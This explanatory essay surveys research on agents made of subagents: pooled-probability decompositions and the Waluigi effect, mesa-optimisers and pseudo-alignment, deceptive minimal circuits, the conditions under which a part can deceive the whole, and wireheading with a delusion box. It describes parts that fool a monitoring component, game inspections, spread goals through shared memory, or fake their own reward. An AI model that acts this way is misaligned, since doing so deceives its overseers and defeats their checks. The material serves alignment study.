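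The argument also bears on Elliott Thornley's earlier AI safety proposal, which was to build AI systems with incomplete preferences so that they would neither resist shutdown nor seek it. The proposal may fail if such systems have a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences. Defenders reply that an agent that plans ahead would gain nothing by filling the gaps, because it can already avoid any plan when it prefers another available one. In the pizza example, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but judge each trade only by the pizza it brings. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is strange, but they think it makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the preferences in advance.

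### Agents as probability distributions

A committee with vetoes chooses between outcomes that are certain, and Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) starts from uncertainty by representing an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. For example, an agent that gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has utilities of −0.22 and −1.61 for them, using natural logarithms.

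Treating what an agent expects as what it wants is more natural when the outcomes are the agent's own outputs. It is odd in other cases, since a forecaster can expect rain without wanting it. Lee and colleagues mainly have in mind a language model, which gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. Training maximises the log probability of the text the model learns from. Lee and colleagues also draw on active inference, a theory related to Friston's free energy principle. It holds that agents act to make their predictions come true, so a hungry agent predicts that it will eat and acts to make that happen.

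To combine several agents into one, we give each a weight β_i, with the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians have two standard ways of pooling opinions:

linear pool: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

logarithmic pool: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The linear pool amounts to drawing one member at random and letting it decide. The logarithmic pool averages the members' utilities and then turns the average back into probabilities. It gives every member a kind of veto, because if one member gives an outcome a probability of zero, so does the pool.

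Lee and colleagues measure whether a member benefits from joining by its *welfare gap*,

Δ_i = Σ P(o) log P_i(o) − Σ P_i(o) log P_i(o),

where both sums run over all outcomes. The first sum is the member's average utility when the pool chooses the outcome, and the second is its average utility when it chooses alone. Here are two cases with three outcomes, two members and equal weights. The two members of each pair are mirror images, so they have the same welfare gap.

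| Members | Logarithmic pool | Utility alone | Utility in the pool | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | −0.54 | −0.51 | +0.03 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.56, 0.22, 0.22) | −0.94 | −1.10 | −0.16 |

In the first case, the square roots of the products are 0.80, 0.0436 and 0.0436, and dividing each by their sum, 0.887, gives the pool. The members share a favourite outcome, and each gives the other's second choice a very low probability, so the favourite becomes more likely and both members gain. In the second case, the favourite's probability rises less, and the probability of each member's least favourite outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.22, which hurts each member more than the favourite's rise helps.

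Lee and colleagues prove that when there are at least three outcomes, members exist who all gain from a logarithmic pool, however many members there are. With only two outcomes, two members can never both gain. If member i gives the first outcome a probability of x_i and the pool gives it x, the welfare gap is

Δ_i = (x − x_i) log(x_i / (1 − x_i)),

so a member gains only if the pool favours that member's preferred outcome more strongly than the member does. But x always lies between the two members' own probabilities. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives 0.79, and the first member gains 0.08 while the second loses 0.25. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the pool gives 0.5 and both lose 0.42.

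Under a linear pool, members who differ can never all gain, however many outcomes there are. The pooled distribution is more spread out than the members' distributions are on average, which means more low-probability outcomes that someone dislikes. For the first pair in the table, the linear pool would be (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), and each member would lose 0.26.

How much a member gains from joining the pool depends on what we assume it would do alone. In the first case, each member could have raised its own average utility by 0.32 by always choosing its favourite outcome, about ten times what it gains from the pool. That comparison is irrelevant if a member can only sample from its own distribution, as when software draws tokens from a fixed language model. But if a member can choose what to do, a positive welfare gap is a poor reason for it to join the pool.

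In some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member. If three members each give a different outcome a probability of 0.98, a member gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome more than 0.98, which can happen for at most one of them. A member can also gain without all of its parts gaining. Lee and colleagues imagine a person who fits well into a productive group but whose desire to sleep does not. They prove that one can split a member that gains into two subagents, without changing the pool, so that one of the subagents loses.

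### Any agent splits in endless ways

Lee and colleagues also prove that one can split any agent that gives every outcome a positive probability into any number of subagents greater than one, all different from one another and from the whole agent. With two equally weighted subagents, one can choose the second freely. The probability that the first gives each outcome is then proportional to the square of the whole agent's probability for that outcome, divided by the second's probability for it.

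A spinner lands on red half the time and on blue and green a quarter of the time each. If the second subagent is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the first must be (8/11, 2/11, 1/11) for their logarithmic pool to match the spinner's distribution, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This pair could be read as one subagent that wants red and another that wants green. The pair (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) also pools to the spinner's distribution, and there one subagent wants red and the other has no preference. Nothing in the cardboard spinner corresponds to either pair.

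So a decomposition doesn't show that the parts exist. Wentworth's committees have the same problem, and it resembles the trick utility function that fits any behaviour. Requiring every subagent to gain from the pool rules out some decompositions, including pairs that are nearly copies of the whole. But a whole that has one decomposition meeting this requirement has infinitely many, because we can change one subagent slightly and adjust another to keep the pool the same, and if the changes are small enough, every subagent will still gain.

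Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their subagents need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model. Finding out whether they do would require looking inside the system or intervening on it, for example by removing the supposed red-loving part and checking whether the rest behaves as the decomposition predicts.

### Luigi and Waluigi

The paper's main application is to the *Waluigi effect*, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. The claim is that after developers train a language model to have a good quality, such as helpfulness, it can become easier to elicit the opposite behaviour.

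In the model, Luigi is a benevolent subagent and Waluigi is one whose log probabilities favor the opposite outputs. Suppose the two possible outputs are helpful and hostile. Luigi gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, Waluigi gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and a neutral subagent gives each 0.5. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the whole agent is helpful 57% of the time. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.5, Waluigi's has to rise to 0.3 and the neutral subagent's has to fall to 0.2 to keep the whole agent's probabilities the same.

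The theorem generalises this. If Luigi's weight increases while the whole changes by less than a certain amount, then either some opposed subagent must gain weight or some subagent similar to Luigi must lose it. Lee and colleagues highlight the case where Waluigi is the only opposed subagent and no other subagent loses weight, and conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise. That case can't arise as stated, because the weights always add up to 1, so if Luigi's and Waluigi's both rise, another must fall. The conclusion holds if the added weight comes from subagents that are neutral towards Luigi, as in the example.

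This result depends mostly on the limit on how much the whole can change. Developers train a model because they want it to behave differently, though they often penalise large changes to preserve its other abilities. If the whole is allowed to become helpful 60% of the time instead of 57%, Luigi can take the extra 0.1 from the neutral subagent and Waluigi's weight can stay at 0.2.

A second theorem supports the remedy of deliberately bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it. The proof treats Waluigi as a new direction in which training can push the model. Because this extra direction affects the bad outputs, the best small change to the model reduces their probability by more than before. However, the comparison allows both strategies the same amount of change during suppression and leaves out the change made by bringing Waluigi out, which could itself make the model worse.

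Lee and colleagues present these results as a theoretical baseline and report no experiments on them. They cite other people's work for the effect, including a newsletter article and a 2023 forum post that popularised the name. The theorems don't establish that a real model contains a Waluigi, or that this remedy would work on one.

### The search for a theory of agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit argues for a more general theory in *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024), written as a conversation with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Companies consist of departments and states of citizens, and it is often useful to take Dennett's intentional stance towards both the larger agent and the smaller ones. Kulveit thinks people understand such systems about as well as they understood conflict before game theory, with scattered insights from many fields but no shared mathematics.

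He has three requirements for the missing theory. It should describe agents at every level with the same kind of mathematical object. It should express real situations, such as a company that wants its employees to be more loyal, or a whole that gains agency at its members' expense. And its objects should represent intentions. He thinks Cartesian frames fall short on the last requirement. He would eventually like to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

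Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post, doubts that hierarchy is the right emphasis but agrees that a theory should determine when a group of agents counts as a single agent. In her toy model, an agent has intent if its choice is the only best one for some goal and some beliefs. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose the toss. Each may have intent, because a player who thinks the opponent will predict any choice of heads or tails does best to toss. The pair does not have intent, because for any goal about how the coins land, a single agent controlling both could do at least as well by choosing heads or tails for each. So, at least in this very simple model, agents with goals can form a group that has none.

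The theory of Lee and colleagues meets Kulveit's first requirement, since pooling distributions produces another distribution. It does less well on conflict, because its members never act to get their way. The two members who gave an outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 each lost 0.42 by pooling. If the first falsely reports a probability of 0.99, the pooled probability rises from 0.5 to 0.83. By its true utilities, the first member then gains 0.05 from pooling, while the second loses 0.88. Nothing in the theory prevents a member from exaggerating or predicts that it will.

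Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper, considers this kind of problem central. He wants a theory of agency that is *scale-free*, meaning it applies equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. Under the standard theory, when expected utility maximisers combine into a larger one, its utility function should be a weighted average of theirs. Ngo objects with the example of two people who each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. The person with the larger weight gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, the combined agent doesn't care who gets it, and the smallest bribe can sway it. They could toss a coin, but the loser would then want to back out, as John did after David's draw.

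Ngo therefore suggests that subagents combine by agreeing on a procedure that none of them can gain by cheating. A familiar example is "I cut, you choose" for dividing a cake. For a whole mind, he proposes that subagents bet against each other on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out their plans, and vote on what to value. He calls this *coalitional agency*, and it is still a sketch.

Some critics think the cake example is unfair to the standard theory. Each slice is usually worth less than the last, and then equal weights lead to an even split. Two people who value all slices equally should be happy to gamble for the whole cake. A more general reply is that any deal that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other amounts to maximising some weighted average, possibly after a coin toss. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers. But when neither side can check what the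 other wants, or trust it with full control, he expects each to keep some power and accept the waste, as countries do when they choose democracy.

Another critic doubts that a scale-free theory could predict much, because how well parts cooperate depends on what selects them. Ants in a colony mostly work together because evolution selects them together. A theory that treated ants and companies alike would still need information about how each got its goals.

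## How a part comes to have its own goal

An agent may give its parts goals when it divides up its work. It may also choose parts by how well they perform, and end up with parts whose goals nobody chose. In *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why an agent might contain parts that work against one another. They call these subgoals, pointers and search.

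### Subgoals

An agent that builds houses needs stairs, so it might create a part to deal with them. Demski and Garrabrant say that it shouldn't create one that cares only about stairs. As long as the house needs stairs, such a part may behave the same way as one that wants stairs for the sake of the house. Both will order timber, for example. But if the client decides on a bungalow, which needs no stairs, the part that wants them for the sake of the house will stop work, while the part that cares only about stairs will have a reason to finish them before anyone can stop it.

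Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* distinguishes terminal value, which we can judge without asking what happens afterwards, from instrumental value, which depends on what we expect something to lead to. Instrumental values can't simply be added up. If a house is worthless without stairs and worthless without a roof, the stairs and the roof each seem to be worth as much as the whole house.

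Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that instrumental goals come with unstated limits. Their example is a baker who cares only about baking one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa. The baker won't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But smashing the eggs while rushing out for cocoa would defeat the purpose of the trip. In a restaurant with several cooks, a cook who uses some of the eggs should put the rest where the others will look for them.

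One reader replied that cooks who know they share an aim would do this anyway, and that the hard part is building something that behaves like such a cook. The same reader said a part can keep its subgoal from harming the main goal either by checking each action against the main goal or by making only small, local and reversible changes. Checking requires access to the main goal, and it takes a lot of work when many parts act at once, because there are so many combinations of actions to check.

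Rohin Shah had made a similar point in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment*. When he writes a post, he tries to write a good one and doesn't think about his wider aims. Yet he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as much as possible. He thinks people may pursue subgoals for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or with only "normal" strategies, and says an unfamiliar strategy would make him consult his overall goals again.

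This answers much of the worry about the stairs. A part that has one week and can only choose from a catalogue of staircases won't take over the timber trade. It could still choose a staircase that blocks the fire exit, and the catalogue also rules out good designs that nobody listed. The rule about normal strategies works only if something can recognise an abnormal one. Shah can use the rest of his mind for that, but a small part of a larger system may have nothing similar to rely on. Someone also has to impose the limits, which is much easier if someone designed the part.

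Another commenter, nostalgebraist, works on models that only choose which items to show a user, and thinks that little could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence made the choice. David Manheim replied that a part without the full objective can't have the goal fully defined, however intelligent it is. They can both be right, because Manheim is talking about whether the part's goal differs from the whole's, and nostalgebraist about how much the part could do to pursue a different goal. But choosing what to show people is less safe than it sounds, because the recommender system that Kenton and colleagues discuss does only that and could still gain by changing people's views.

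### Pointers

The house-builder could try to avoid the problem by giving the stairs part the house-builder's whole goal. The part would then have to work out what makes a good house before it could choose a staircase, and the builder would contain a second house-builder. A part is useful because its task is smaller than the whole task, so the builder has to give it something simpler that still guides it toward the main goal, such as a specification or a score.

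Another of Wentworth and Lorell's readers suggests using prices. Suppose a plain staircase has a quality of 5 and takes up 4 square metres, while a grand one has a quality of 9 and takes up 12. A part that considers only quality picks the grand one. If the builder charges it 1 point per square metre, the plain staircase is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and the grand one 9 − 12 = −3, so the part picks the plain one without knowing what the other rooms are for. But this works only if the builder gets the price right. At a quarter of a point per square metre, the part picks the grand staircase again, because it is worth 6 and the plain one 4. Some costs are also hard to price, and the discussion gives damage to a reputation as an example.

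Even with a good specification, the builder must still check whether the part has met it. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to tell a part to "do X" rather than "convince the wider system that I'm doing X". Suppose a sound staircase takes ten days to build, and a flimsy one that will survive a single inspection takes four. In 30 days, a part can pass three inspections with sound staircases or seven with flimsy ones. If it is scored on the number of inspections passed, it gets a higher score by building flimsy ones. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it.

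The same thing could happen inside a mind. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that wants accurate beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the belief part, it may do better by fooling that part than by improving the world. Shah thinks the main flaw in this design is that the belief part doesn't observe the agent's actions. If it knew that the acting part had just hung a photograph of food in front of the agent's eyes, it wouldn't mistake the photograph for food.

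A reader asked how the part that wants accurate beliefs could be too strong. Garrabrant answered that this part might accept some errors now to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control. It could then use that control to make the world easier to predict, and the simplest way is to "destroy all the surprising things". He considers this unrealistic, and expects an agent is much more likely to go wrong in a way unrelated to what its designers asked for.

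Demski and Garrabrant think subgoals and pointers may not be so difficult when people design the parts or the agent creates them deliberately. They worry more about parts that nobody designed.

### Search

People who can't write a good translation program can write a program that searches for one by adjusting a network until its translations score well. If the problem is hard enough and the search is powerful enough, the network it finds may itself search for something.

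*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the usual terms for describing how a part comes to have its own goal. An *optimiser* searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents internally. A *base optimiser* is the process that selects a system, such as gradient descent, which improves a network by making many small changes to its weights. If the selected system is also an optimiser, it is called a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The base optimiser selects systems using the *base objective*, and the mesa-optimiser searches using its own *mesa-objective*.

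By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the goal an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, if only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that itself runs a search, and warns against taking the term to mean a subagent that emerges inside the network. A mesa-optimiser is a part, in the sense used here, only when the network belongs to a larger system, as AlphaGo's policy network did.

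Training doesn't always produce a searcher. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why varied tasks should favour inner search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the range of remaining policies. The base optimiser has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on finding a searcher that contributes x bits of its own in any situation, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

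(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Suppose that P is 100 and that a searcher contributing x bits costs x² bits to find.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation with no searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A searcher is hardly worth having when there are only two situations, but with twenty, the base optimiser does best to use all its bits on finding a searcher. The exact numbers depend on how hard a searcher is assumed to be to find.

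A more general cause of the trend is that a search can help in every situation, while a rule tuned for one situation helps only there.

Inner search can also save space. A list of every turn through one enormous maze is longer than a general method for solving mazes, so a base optimiser that prefers short programs might find the general method even if it trains on only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in larger networks, in networks with memory, and on tasks that involve predicting people, who are optimisers themselves. Penalties on computing time should make it less likely, and so should a search that the designers have already built in. Gradient descent may also never produce a searcher, because much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score at all.

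*Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, comes to a similar conclusion about *reward-seeking*, or choosing actions because they are expected to earn reward. In its mathematical model, more varied training favours reasoning about reward over task-specific skills, provided that this reasoning helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as those skills do. The model is untested and makes strong assumptions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure such pressures in real training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) studied one open model and failed to reproduce an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

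### How the objectives come apart

A base optimiser selects systems mainly by their outputs, so it can't distinguish between objectives that produce the same outputs in training. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, these objectives have to agree only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects.

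More informative training data don't always help determine which goal a system learns. Suppose a system is rewarded for light, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which lights it ten seconds later. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But a system whose goal is to press the button and a system whose goal is light will both press it as often as they can, so they get the same reward.

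Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective in training but not everywhere else. Their examples include three robots that all learn to clean floors.

| What the robot wants | Why it cleans in training | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| To sweep dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping makes floors clean | It can scatter the dust and sweep again |
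| Dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | It finds the soil in a potted plant |
| As little matter in existence as possible | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | It learns that the dirt still exists |

The third robot is useful only because of its mistake, so a more knowledgeable part is not necessarily safer. A network can also end up with a different objective because it is too small to represent the base objective exactly.

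Hubinger and colleagues argue that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned, because many wrong objectives fit the training data as well as the right one. The number of wrong objectives proves little by itself, since training might favour the right one. Their stronger argument is that a wrong objective can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply dislikes pain needs far less computation to avoid stubbing its toe. In the same way, a base optimiser can greatly reduce the computation a part needs by giving it an objective that is easy to pursue and usually leads to the right result. A penalty on computing time could therefore make inner search less likely, but make the searchers that do arise more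 likely to have the wrong objective.

### Daemons and the smallest circuit

These ideas developed from the earlier idea of a "daemon". Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses the word for an optimiser that forms inside a system under heavy optimisation. Its classic example is humans, who were produced by natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace the term, partly because it encourages people to imagine something human.

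Arbital lists four conditions, any one of which would prevent the problem. The optimisation could be too weak to produce a daemon, or the possible solutions could be too limited to include one. The agent could understand the danger well enough to avoid creating other reasoners. Or it could create only reasoners that share all its goals and safety properties, though the difficulty with pointers makes this hard.

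In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Jessica Taylor asks why an agent would need such a part. Suppose agent A wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or simulate an alien civilisation, B, and ask B for a design. B may have reasons to provide a working rocket, but could fill it with robots that serve B's own aims. It seems odd that A should learn more about rockets by thinking about how B thinks about them than by thinking about them itself.

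Taylor's toy model shows when this could happen. A rocket design works only if a hash function turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros. Hash functions scramble their inputs so thoroughly that A can easily check a design but has no practical way of finding one that works. B knows two working designs, one of them treacherous, and sends A the treacherous one. A checks it and uses it, because A would rather have a treacherous rocket than none.

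If A knew both designs, it would choose the honest one and ignore B. A is running the simulation, so in principle it should be able to learn whatever B knows. An ideal agent might therefore not need daemons. A reader replied that extracting the knowledge could take unreasonably long, in which case a real agent might still have to rely on B.

Paul Christiano made this problem more precise in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). He asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could be a daemon. Suppose a daemon predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. We could replace the part that works out whether to predict well with the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, and it could never decide to stop predicting well. So it seems the smallest circuit shouldn't contain a daemon. One obstacle to a proof is that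 the daemon's reasoning may be so tangled up with the useful work that no efficient procedure could separate them.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger shows that they can be, under two assumptions. The first is that, for some family of tasks, such as classifying images after seeing some labelled examples, the smallest circuit for the whole family trains a model on the examples and then runs it. The second is that this model is deceptive for one of the tasks. Hubinger combines the family into a single task and proves that its smallest circuit also behaves deceptively in some cases. The circuit has to be small, but it doesn't have to search for small models.

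Shah objected that people train models because they can't write the solution down directly, and that the smallest circuit could just contain the solution. Hubinger replied that with enough tasks, a list of solutions would take up more room than a method for learning them. Shah agreed that a list wouldn't work for an unlimited number of tasks, but still expected good shortcuts to beat learning. Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use facts about deception or even search, and would work for any other property. The proof shows that if a family of tasks has a deceptive smallest circuit, some single task has one too. The hard question is still whether any such family exists.

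Later writers drew different conclusions. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cites Hubinger's argument against the hope that limiting computing time would eliminate deceptive reasoning. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, from the same year, questions the proof and notes that counting a circuit's gates differs from counting a program's steps. Christiano thought the question had little direct importance because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity.

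### Signs that a part has its own objective

A system can be an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense without quite having a goal of its own. A car's route planner is an optimiser because it searches through possible roads and represents the destination internally. But the driver supplies the destination, and the planner drops it as soon as the driver enters another. Similarly, a football analyst can work out how next week's opponents should attack without wanting them to score. It is less clear whether training could produce a very general planner without also giving it aims of its own.

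Goals can also exist without the ability to act on them. A patient in a coma may have had clear wishes about treatment, but the doctor has to plan how to carry them out and then do it. So an investigator who finds a goal represented in a system still has to check whether anything uses it.

Other parts behave as if they had a goal only because selection shaped them. *Physics of RL* describes the extreme case of a system that memorises a good action for every situation in training and so earns a high reward without representing reward. If someone blocks a corridor that was always open in training, such a system may walk into the obstacle, while a system that searches can look for another way round. The difference is not always clear, because a flexible enough set of rules could also get round the obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues say they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient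 for a coherent objective.

The best evidence that a part has acquired its own objective is therefore that it searches over options, represents a target, and keeps pursuing that target even when doing so no longer meets the criterion the part was selected for meeting. The agent trained on red doors would show all three if it represented red objects, looked for routes to them, and kept doing so in mazes where reaching them earned no reward. The route planner searches and represents a target, but the target is the driver's. The memorising system may keep repeating actions that no longer earn reward, but it neither searches nor represents a target.

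A part can work against the whole without abandoning the criterion that selected it. For example, engineers trained the phone's number store on lookups. Its objective never departs from that criterion, but it still keeps the number that is always busy. Hubinger and colleagues call this mismatch between the base objective and what the designers wanted a failure of *outer alignment*. A mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective is a failure of *inner alignment*, and only that kind shows up as a part abandoning the criterion that selected it.

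## Why some parts can deceive the whole and others cannot

A part with its own objective may still have nothing to gain by misleading the rest of the agent, or no means of doing it. Work on incentives and on subsystems suggests four conditions for a part to be able to deceive the whole:

- The part chooses its outputs for their effect on a score of its own.
- The score depends on what other parts believe or do.
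- The part's outputs can reach those beliefs and actions, or the score itself.
- The part can model its surroundings and search its options well enough to find the opportunity.

The score can be a reward, a utility, a bonus, or anything else the part's choices tend to raise. Nobody has proved the list is complete, but it sorts the standard examples fairly well.

Much of the explanation comes from research on instrumental goals. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves the rule that researchers applied to the actor and the critic: an agent can have a reason to influence something only if arrows lead from its decision to that thing and from there to its score.

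When the striker tells the coach that the free teammate looked offside, the excuse affects what the coach believes. That belief affects whether the striker plays next week, and so the striker's bonus. The striker therefore has an incentive to influence what the coach believes. Facing a worse goalkeeper would also help, but the striker can't choose one. The striker also wears out the grass in front of the goal, but gains nothing from that. So the striker has no incentive to bring about either.

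Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow only means that one thing can affect another. For example, the coach may ignore all excuses even if the diagram has an arrow from excuses to the coach. Even a part that meets all four conditions may have no reason to deceive. A defender who only wants the team to win might be good at fooling the coach, but has no reason to do it, because a coach with false beliefs would pick a worse team.

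| Part | Does it choose outputs for a score? | Does the score depend on other parts? | Can its outputs reach them? | Can it find the opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address book | No | It has no score | Yes | No |
| Phone's number store, trained on lookups | Yes, through training | Yes, on how often the phone redials | Yes | By trial and error |
| Reward circuit | Yes, if it finds new routes to its signal | Yes, on what the animal does | Yes, if it steers the animal | Depends on how well it learns |
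| Striker | Yes | Yes, on whom the coach picks | Yes | Yes |

### Why memory is usually harmless

An address book has a lot of influence over its owner, who may have no other source for a friend's number, and a wrong entry can do as much damage as a lie. But the book returns whatever number it holds, regardless of what the owner will do next. That is why it failed the causal test of whether a part adapts, and why its mistakes don't favour any particular result.

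That makes them easy to guard against. If the owner keeps two address books, each with independent errors in 1% of its entries, only about one name in 10,000 will be wrong in both. A coach who questions two players gets much less protection, because they may have agreed on a story.

Other parts can still use the whole's memory to deceive it. If a player alters the coach's notes, the coach will believe something false, but the deceiver is the player, not the notes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a similar danger for AI systems that keep notes between tasks. If one running copy of a system adopts an ambitious goal, it might spread the goal by writing to a memory that other copies read, though the memory itself would not pursue the goal.

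Unlike an address book, a learned world-model also predicts things that nobody has stored in it. One can still see it as a passive data structure, a huge collection of concepts and links that other processes read and edit. On this view, a false belief in the model is a mistake, not an attempt to deceive the rest of the agent.

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* gives two reasons to expect training to keep it that way. One is that most learners train on answers that already exist. A language model learns to guess the next word of a text that someone may have written years ago. No guess can change the text, so training can't reward a guess for making the text more predictable. But if a model forecast when a train would arrive, and its forecast could delay the train, training could reward forecasts that made the arrival time easier to predict.

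The other reason is the way training assigns credit. Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error by working back through the program's intended steps. Suppose a guess happened to disturb the computer's hardware and so changed the recorded answer. Backpropagation would give the weights no credit for this, because the disturbance wasn't one of those steps. Learning by trial and error would give them credit, because it repeats whatever came before a success.

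### Records that survive because of their effects

The argument fails when someone acts on the model's beliefs without telling it. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes people who secretly watch a model's expectations about share prices. They buy when it expects a rise, pushing the price up, and do nothing when it expects a fall.

Suppose prices would otherwise rise half the time, but people buy when the model predicts a rise, and their buying turns half of the falls into rises. Predicting a rise is then correct 75% of the time, and predicting a fall only 50%, so the model gradually stops predicting falls. It keeps predicting rises because those predictions lead people to buy, although it never had the goal of influencing anyone.

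The simplest remedy is to give the model data on the purchases. It can then learn that its expectation led people to buy, and that their buying raised prices. People could also avoid acting on the model's expectations, or keep the effects of their actions out of its data.

Something similar can happen in a plain memory. A phone might delete any number its owner hasn't called for a month. Suppose it holds 100 numbers, and someone has marked 50 of them "urgent" at random. Each month the owner calls 90% of the remaining urgent numbers and 50% of the others. After three months, about 36 urgent numbers and 6 others are left, so the share marked "urgent" has risen from 50% to about 85%. The entries have no goals, but the deletion rule selects them for their effect on the owner, and an observer might wrongly conclude that most of the owner's friends had emergencies.

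So selection alone can satisfy, in a weak form, the condition about choosing outputs for their effects. Any memory that discards what the system doesn't use is worth checking for this. The selection in the phone is slow, though, and can only favour labels that are already there. It can't produce a better one when the owner becomes suspicious.

Could a predictor go further and choose predictions for their effects? In an example from *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, people ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about that material. Its answer determines what it must predict next, so it might seem to have a reason to name a material whose articles are easy to predict.

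A commenter replies that training gives it no such reason. If the system predicts an EU law about potatoes and the law turns out to be about corn, training makes "corn" more likely, whether or not "potatoes" would have led to easier predictions later. Training may settle on predictions that make themselves true, but it doesn't select for the ones that make the world most predictable.

The post agrees that training doesn't reward manipulation but suggests that bad reasoning could still cause it. Suppose the system realises that predicting X would lead to Y, which it considers unlikely. It should conclude that Y is more likely than it thought. If it instead decides that X must be unlikely, it is choosing its prediction partly for its consequences. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, written two years later by the same author, treats this as one ordinary reasoning error among many,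 which a system would probably learn to correct. The later view seems better, because a system that occasionally makes this error is far from searching for useful lies.

### Parts that seek reward

*Wireheading* means raising a reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into their own brains. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied a more general version using an imaginary *delusion box*, which sits between an agent and the world and can be programmed by the agent to change any observation before it reaches the agent. They asked which of four ideal agents would use the box.

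| What the agent seeks | Does it keep using the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can replace every reward with the highest one |
| Reaching a goal, as judged by its observations | Yes | It can show itself that it has succeeded |
| Correct predictions | Yes | It can show itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge | No | It can't learn about the world from the box |

For the reward-seeking agent, suppose the highest reward is 1, the agent expects an average of r when it doesn't use the box, and p is the probability it gives to the box being there. Trying the box earns at least p on average. Leaving it alone earns at most pr + (1 − p), even if we generously assume that the agent would get full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

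p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that gets half the possible reward will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that already gets 90% may wait until it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent is much easier to persuade, because in this model each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent will try the box even if the box has only a 1 in 128 chance of working.

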